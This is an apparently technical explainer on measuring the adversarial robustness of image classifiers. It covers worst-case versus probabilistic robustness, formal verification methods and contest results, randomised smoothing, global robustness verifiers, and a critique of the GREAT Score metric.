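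An adversarial patch can change the pixels in one area to any value but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. It can change each colour value by up to 1, compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and its ℓ2 size can reach about 87, compared with the usual budget of 3. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images with patches that earlier researchers had optimised against three older networks. It also combined the patches with natural noise. Models that use attention across the whole image resisted the combination better than convolutional ones, but according to the paper they aren't yet ready for real-world use. The study compares architectures, so it doesn't show how much training against ℓp attacks helps against patches.

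### Worst cases and common failures

An adversarial example proves that the classifier can fail near an image, but it doesn't show how often random changes would make it fail there. In the earlier calculation for a linear classifier, using the weights to choose the sign of each change had more than fifty times the effect of choosing signs at random. When all d weights have the same absolute value, the worst-case change in the score is √d times the standard deviation of the random change, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10.

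The next table compares four images that the attacker can push over the decision boundary with the same ε. They have different margins, meaning the distance the score must move before the label changes.

| Margin, as a share of the worst-case change | Margin in standard deviations of the random change | Chance that random signs change the label |
|---|---|---|
| just under 100% | 55 | about 10^−925 |
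| 50% | 28 | below 10^−166 |
| 10% | 5.5 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 5% | 2.8 | about 0.3% |

An attack succeeds on all four images, so robust accuracy on them is zero. Random noise of the same size would change the last image's label about three times in a thousand, and in practice would never change the first image's label. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, a perturbation in a random direction usually has to be about √d times as long as the smallest label-changing one, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of components in the image. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image, and their estimates fitted the best networks of the time well. If the smallest label-changing perturbation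 of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 0.25, random noise needs a length of around 14. Noise of that length typically changes each component by about a quarter of its full range, which is easy to see.

Fawzi and colleagues also found that an attacker needs only a little control to do much better than chance. If the attacker can choose the best combination of m random directions, the required perturbation falls from √d to √(d/m) times the minimum. With 31 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of d, it is only about ten times the minimum. Adversarial examples can therefore be extremely rare among random perturbations but still not hard to reach for an attacker with partial control.

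The frequency of failure has its own measure, called probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it as the probability that the label stays correct when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution:

PR(x) = probability that f labels x + δ as y, with δ drawn at random.

The risk of failure depends on the distribution of perturbations, so uniform noise, camera blur and rain each give a different figure for the same image and classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep this risk below an acceptable level. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) adds that adversarial training may sacrifice too much to guard against rare events, because adversarial examples seem to come from regions of small volume.

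Worst-case and random robustness are related. *PRBench* compared training methods on 229 models and seven image collections and found that adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept clean accuracy higher but left the models weaker against attacks. A developer can therefore expect a defence against attacks to help with noise as well, but can't convert a robust accuracy of 57% into a failure rate.

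### Is the worst case what security needs?

Security researchers can reply that the rarity of a failure doesn't matter when an attacker is searching for it. PGD takes a few seconds to find a failure that random perturbations would produce once in 10^166 trials. This reply is right when someone wants the classifier to fail, can set pixel values precisely, and has either the model's gradients or a good substitute. It doesn't apply to image changes that no one chooses, such as those caused by rain.

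The search also has to match what a real attacker can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that security research on a set of attack rules should give at least one realistic situation where those rules apply. The ℓ∞ ball around a given image suits an attacker who must use that particular image and hide the change from a person who sees it. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, rotate it, add a border or choose another picture, and needs only to keep it recognisable. Under these looser rules, low robust accuracy still indicates a problem, but high robust accuracy gives little assurance because it excludes only attacks that stay inside the ball.

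Robust accuracy also takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over images, so it can understate the chance of success for an attacker who can choose the image. Suppose the true robust accuracy is 57% and the attacker has ten suitable pictures, chosen independently of the classifier. The chance that the classifier is locally robust at all ten is 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. An attacker with white-box access and a good enough search would almost certainly find at least one picture that works.

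## What can proofs and statistical estimates add to attack results?

When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the budget. A proof can rule that out, but usually only for one image at a time and for small or specially trained networks. Researchers have also tried to cover all images, or a distribution of them, by proving more general properties or by sampling.

### Proving that one neighbourhood is safe

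A verifier tries to show that the margin, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, is positive for every permitted image. The three-pixel classifier is small enough to verify by hand. Its margin is m = 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + h, where h = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.8). At the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.90), the margin is 0.20. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 0.06.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges of values through the network. Here x₁ lies between 0.44 and 0.56, x₂ between 0.34 and 0.46, and x₃ between 0.84 and 0.96. The part of m without h is therefore at least −0.04. Since h is at least 0, m is also at least −0.04, which does not prove that m stays positive. The bound is too low because it combines the highest values of all three pixels with h = 0, although h would be 0.14 at that point.

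Treating the two states of h separately gives a better bound:

- If h is off, x₁ + 3x₂ is at most 1.8. The smallest possible margin is then 0.0067, at (0.56, 0.413, 0.96).
- If h is on, m equals 0.7 − x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, and its smallest value is again 0.0067, at the same point.

The margin is positive in both cases, so no adversarial example exists within 0.06. For this image, the range method can rule out adversarial examples only up to 0.05, while splitting can do so up to the true minimum of 0.0625. The smallest perturbation that FMN found in six rounds was 0.0663.

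*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the range method (interval bound propagation) as the incomplete verifier that requires the least computation. An incomplete verifier never certifies an image that isn't robust, but it may fail to certify one that is. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time.

One complete method is mixed-integer programming. It describes each ReLU with linear constraints and a variable z that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the input a of the unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then h = max(0, a) is equivalent to

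h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l·(1 − z).

A general-purpose solver then looks for the smallest margin. The other common method, branch and bound, quickly computes a bound for each case and splits a case further only if its bound is negative.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU that can switch on or off within the neighbourhood may double the number of cases, so fifty of them can produce about 10^15 cases. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) notes that robustness verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, and that exact methods can take exponential time.

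A reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, shows why. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A or not B or C". To turn it into a robustness problem, give a network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three terms, counting a variable as xᵢ and a negated one as 1 − xᵢ. One ReLU computes max(0, 1 − s), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Then set the right logit to 0.5 and the wrong logit to

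1 − (sum of the clause units) − (sum of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) over the variables).

The last sum penalises inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs per variable are enough to compute it. The wrong logit reaches 1 at any choice of values that satisfies every clause, and never rises above 0 if no such choice exists. The network correctly labels the grey image with every xᵢ at 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 around that image covers every possible input. An adversarial example therefore exists within this budget exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

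*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason evaluators use attacks and accept an upper bound on robust accuracy. But worst-case hardness does not make every case slow. The 2026 verification contest included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

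### What size of network can verifiers handle?

The winner among the contest's 13 tools was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on a GPU. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, many of which had nothing to do with images. These are its results on four sets of image classifiers:

| Classifier | Parameters | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
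|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its 18 problems the attacker can change only one pixel, and few units can switch in such a small neighbourhood. The transformers are tiny, yet the verifier could not decide 77 of their 200 problems within 100 seconds each, even with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The first three sets leave out images that simpler bounds can certify, so the verifier's success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

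One entry, SuperSimple, ran PGD and then tried bounds that take little compute, without splitting. On the CIFAR-100 networks it found 33 adversarial examples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced no proofs. On this set, branch and bound added proofs but no further adversarial examples.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer problems were robust, 77 more than the winner. That result is doubtful because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the contest accepts a claim of robustness unless another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision, so the two can disagree very close to a boundary. Ladner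 and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### A range for robust accuracy

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that the share of images a verifier certifies is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while a strong attack gives an upper bound. The developer of the networks used in one set of contest problems had first run the verifier α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Images that ran out of time were left undecided. The other uncertified images were either misclassified to begin with or had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The last column is the sum of the certified and undecided shares.

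| CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

At 2/255, the first network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. At 8/255, the range is only 1.34 points wide, and attack results alone could not establish a range that narrow.

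This precision comes with lower accuracy figures. The networks in the table were trained to be easy to certify, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as state of the art for certified robustness. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack at 8/255, about twice the upper bound for CNN-7. A developer therefore has to choose between a network with a much higher measured robust accuracy, which a better attack might lower, and one with a proven minimum.

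Proofs are harder to obtain for some norms than for others. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared certified margins with the margins PGD reached under ℓ2. The standard linear bounds were extremely loose, especially on the larger CIFAR-10 network, but bounds designed for the ℓ2 ball closed much of the gap.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach changes the classifier so that proofs become easier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. Suppose a share p of all noisy copies of x would get the label y. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can't lower that share below

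Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label remains y as long as this share is above one half, which holds whenever r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 0.58, slightly more than the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The evaluator can't test every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with a small chance that the estimate of p is too high. If all 100,000 sampled copies get the label y, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which certifies a radius of 0.95. This takes 100,000 forward passes for one image, about ten times AutoAttack's maximum.

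Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the noise usually lowers clean accuracy.

Smoothing, like exact verification, certifies the neighbourhood of one image at a time. Certificates for 10,000 test images therefore don't cover a new photograph, but the user can try to certify the new image and reject it if certification fails.

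### What could "robust everywhere" mean?

The simplest definition of global robustness requires that no perturbation within ε changes the label of any image. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that no classifier with at least two labels can meet this definition, because a perturbation within ε can always change the label of an image right beside a boundary.

One repair is to require robustness only for images whose margin is at least some threshold k, which excludes images near the boundary. The three-pixel classifier shows that this definition can work. Whether h is on or off, the absolute values of the margin's three slopes add up to 4, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the margin by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.04, every image with a margin above 0.16 keeps its label, including untested images. A lower threshold would fail because (0.80, 0.10, 0.64) has a margin of exactly 0.16 and reaches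 the boundary when every pixel rises by 0.04.

The figure of 4 is the margin's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change. The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, and upper bounds that are easy to compute tend to be much too high.

Another fix is to let the classifier abstain. If the three-pixel classifier returns "don't know" whenever the winning logit leads by 0.16 or less, a perturbation of up to 0.04 can turn an answer into an abstention but never into a different answer. A classifier that always abstains also has this property, so a developer has to report how often the classifier abstains on ordinary images.

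The third repair allows failures but requires them to be rare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define the robustness risk as the probability that an image drawn at random from a stated distribution has an adversarial example within the budget. The result depends on the distribution. If it is uniform over all possible pixel values, nearly every image is noise, so they propose using a probabilistic program, a generator whose structure an expert designs to produce only meaningful images.

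### A verifier for global robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the definition with a margin threshold, and their verifier, VHAGaR, computes the smallest threshold that satisfies it for a given class and perturbation. VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network in one mixed-integer program, one for an unknown image and one for its perturbed version. The solver looks for the largest margin on the first image for which the second still gets a different label. It raises a lower bound on the threshold when it finds a pair with a larger margin, and lowers an upper bound as it rules out larger margins, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid range.

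VHAGaR makes this practical with two additions. It finds relations between corresponding units in the two copies, which rules out many combinations of units being on or off. It also starts with an attack that chooses both the image and its perturbation, which gives the solver a good first lower bound. Together, these additions made the verifier 78.6 times faster than the integer program alone.

The table gives averages over pairs of classes, with a limit of three hours per pair. Margins are percentages of the largest margin the network can give any input.

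| Network | Neurons | Perturbation | Threshold | Largest margin in the dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57% to 58% | 73% | 3.9 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23% to 44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | rotation up to 10° | 79% | 42% | 1.6 min |
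| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | 9 × 9 black square | 24% to 25% | 43% | 7.4 min |

Comparing the last two columns of margins shows whether each guarantee covers any real digits. For the largest network under ℓ∞, the guarantee starts at a margin of 25%, and some real digits have margins as high as 42%, so it covers at least some of them. For rotations, it starts at 79%, well above the margin of any digit in the dataset, so it is true but covers no image that anyone is likely to submit. For the 550-neuron network under ℓ∞, the proved guarantee starts at 44% and also covers no digit in the dataset, although a tighter upper bound might change that.

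The thresholds are high partly because the search includes every possible input. An image of meaningless noise can have a large margin and still be easy to perturb, and such an image raises the threshold for real images too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could restrict the search to meaningful images if there were a formal definition of them, but generally there isn't one.

VHAGaR's proof shows that sampling can underestimate the largest margin a perturbation can overcome. Across 70,000 images from the dataset, the largest margin overcome on the 2,077-neuron network under ℓ∞ was 12%, about half the true threshold. However, sampling took well under a minute and works on networks of any size, while the largest network used with VHAGaR has only 2,077 neurons.

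### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, try to measure global robustness on large networks. They define it as the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, over a whole distribution of images. Since the true distribution is unknown, they draw images from a generative model instead. For each generated image of class c they compute

g = √(π/2) · max(p_c − p_k, 0),

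where p_c is the classifier's score for the right class and p_k its highest score for any other, both between 0 and 1. The GREAT Score is the average of g, usually over 500 images.

They present g as a certified ℓ2 radius for each image, and the average of g as a lower bound on the true average distance. Neither claim holds in general. For the linear three-pixel classifier, the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.90) is an ℓ2 distance of 0.082 from the boundary. Multiplying the classifier's logits by 1,000 doesn't move the boundary, but it pushes the softmax scores to almost exactly 1 and 0, so g becomes 1.25, about 15 times the true distance. If a generator always produced this image, the average would be too large by the same factor.

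The proof wrongly relies on the fact that a function averaged over Gaussian noise can't change quickly when its input shifts. In GREAT Score, the noise is the generator's random input, while the attacker shifts the finished image, so the fact does not apply. On the 17 CIFAR-10 models tested, the average score was below the average perturbation found by the Carlini and Wagner attack. That is consistent with the score being a lower bound but can't establish it, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

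The score may still be useful for ranking models. Its rank correlation with RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking of the 17 models was 0.66, where 1 means the same order. Calibration raised this to 0.90 by rescaling the outputs so that the scores matched the sizes of perturbations found by an attack, so the higher figure partly depends on attack results. The correlation also depends heavily on the output function. When this was changed to softmax with an adjustable scale, the best correlation was −0.50, which means the ranking was partly reversed.

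On ImageNet the correlation was 0.8, but with only five models, about one in fifteen random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. The test also compared an ℓ2 score with an ℓ∞ ranking, because RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, and the theory behind the score covers only ℓ2.

Its main advantage is speed. It needs one forward pass through the classifier per image, while AutoAttack took roughly 450 to 1,800 times as long on the same images. It also works on black-box classifiers that return scores. Li, Chen and Ho used it to test six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses.

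The generator can distort the result. For all 17 models, AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 measured robust accuracy 5 to 14 percentage points higher on generated images than on the real test set. The generated images were evidently easier, so a score based on them may overstate a classifier's robustness on real photographs. Generators that produced better images also gave rankings closer to RobustBench's.

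The number of images is a smaller problem. With 500 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives an error of at most 0.08 in the sample average with 95% confidence. The guarantee that Li, Chen and Ho prove is much looser. It allows an error of about 0.8, which is larger than any uncalibrated score they report for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

### How often does a random perturbation cause a failure?

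Probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier's label stays the same under a random perturbation, is easier to estimate than worst-case robustness because it only requires random sampling. But confirming a very low failure rate takes a very large sample. If n random perturbations cause no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a classifier fails on fewer than one in a billion perturbations of a single image would therefore take about three billion forward passes.

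Li, Zhao and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first is to assume that the margin follows a normal distribution when the perturbation is random. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and if the mean is six standard deviations above zero, the failure rate is about one in a billion. They found that the assumption works well for small perturbations, but a small error in the shape of the distribution can change the estimated failure rate a lot that far from the mean.

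The second shortcut, adaptive multi-level splitting, approaches the failure in stages:

1. Draw M random perturbations and keep the fraction with the smallest margins, such as 10%.
2. Make new perturbations from the survivors by small random moves, rejecting any whose margin is above the level just reached, until there are M again.
3. Repeat until the kept perturbations change the label.

If splitting takes nine stages that each keep 10% of the samples, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion, and the estimate takes thousands of passes instead of billions. Splitting would take too long to run on every image, so their method uses the normal approximation for all of them and runs splitting on some to correct it.

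They then plot the share of images whose failure rate is at most t against t. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 images, assuming each image's estimated failure rate is correct.

A classifier with a low failure rate can still fail in the worst case. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that rare failures are tolerable because injected noise or randomised smoothing can reduce the threat from attacks. That is reasonable if the developer deploys such a defence, since smoothing turns a low failure rate under Gaussian noise into a guarantee against every small ℓ2 perturbation. Without such a defence, an attacker can search for the rare failures directly.

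Sampling can give wrong answers when it is used in place of proof. SobolBox, an entry in the verification contest, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and local search, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 problems about image generators, SobolBox solved 19 and gave two incorrect answers.

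### Attacks that look beyond one image

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the label on many images. For a linear classifier with two classes, the best ℓ∞ perturbation is the same for every image with the same label, apart from clipping, because it depends only on the signs of the weights. For a network, the attacker can look for one by maximising the average loss over a collection of images:

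maximise the average of L(x + δ, y) over the images, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

After this search, the attacker can add δ to a new image without further computation. The evaluator can also test δ on new images and apply ordinary statistics. If δ causes errors on 60% of 1,000 new images, true robust accuracy on the whole collection is probably at most about 43%. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness because each image may still have its own adversarial perturbation, and attacking each image separately will usually find more errors.

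Global attacks vary the image as well as the perturbation. Hu and colleagues, for example, search for two nearby images with different labels. Every useful classifier has such pairs, so a pair is informative only if the first image has a large margin. VHAGaR's opening attack searches for these large-margin pairs, and each one proves that the threshold for global robustness must be higher than the first image's margin. The attack can't show how much higher, and a person still has to check whether the image resembles a real photograph.
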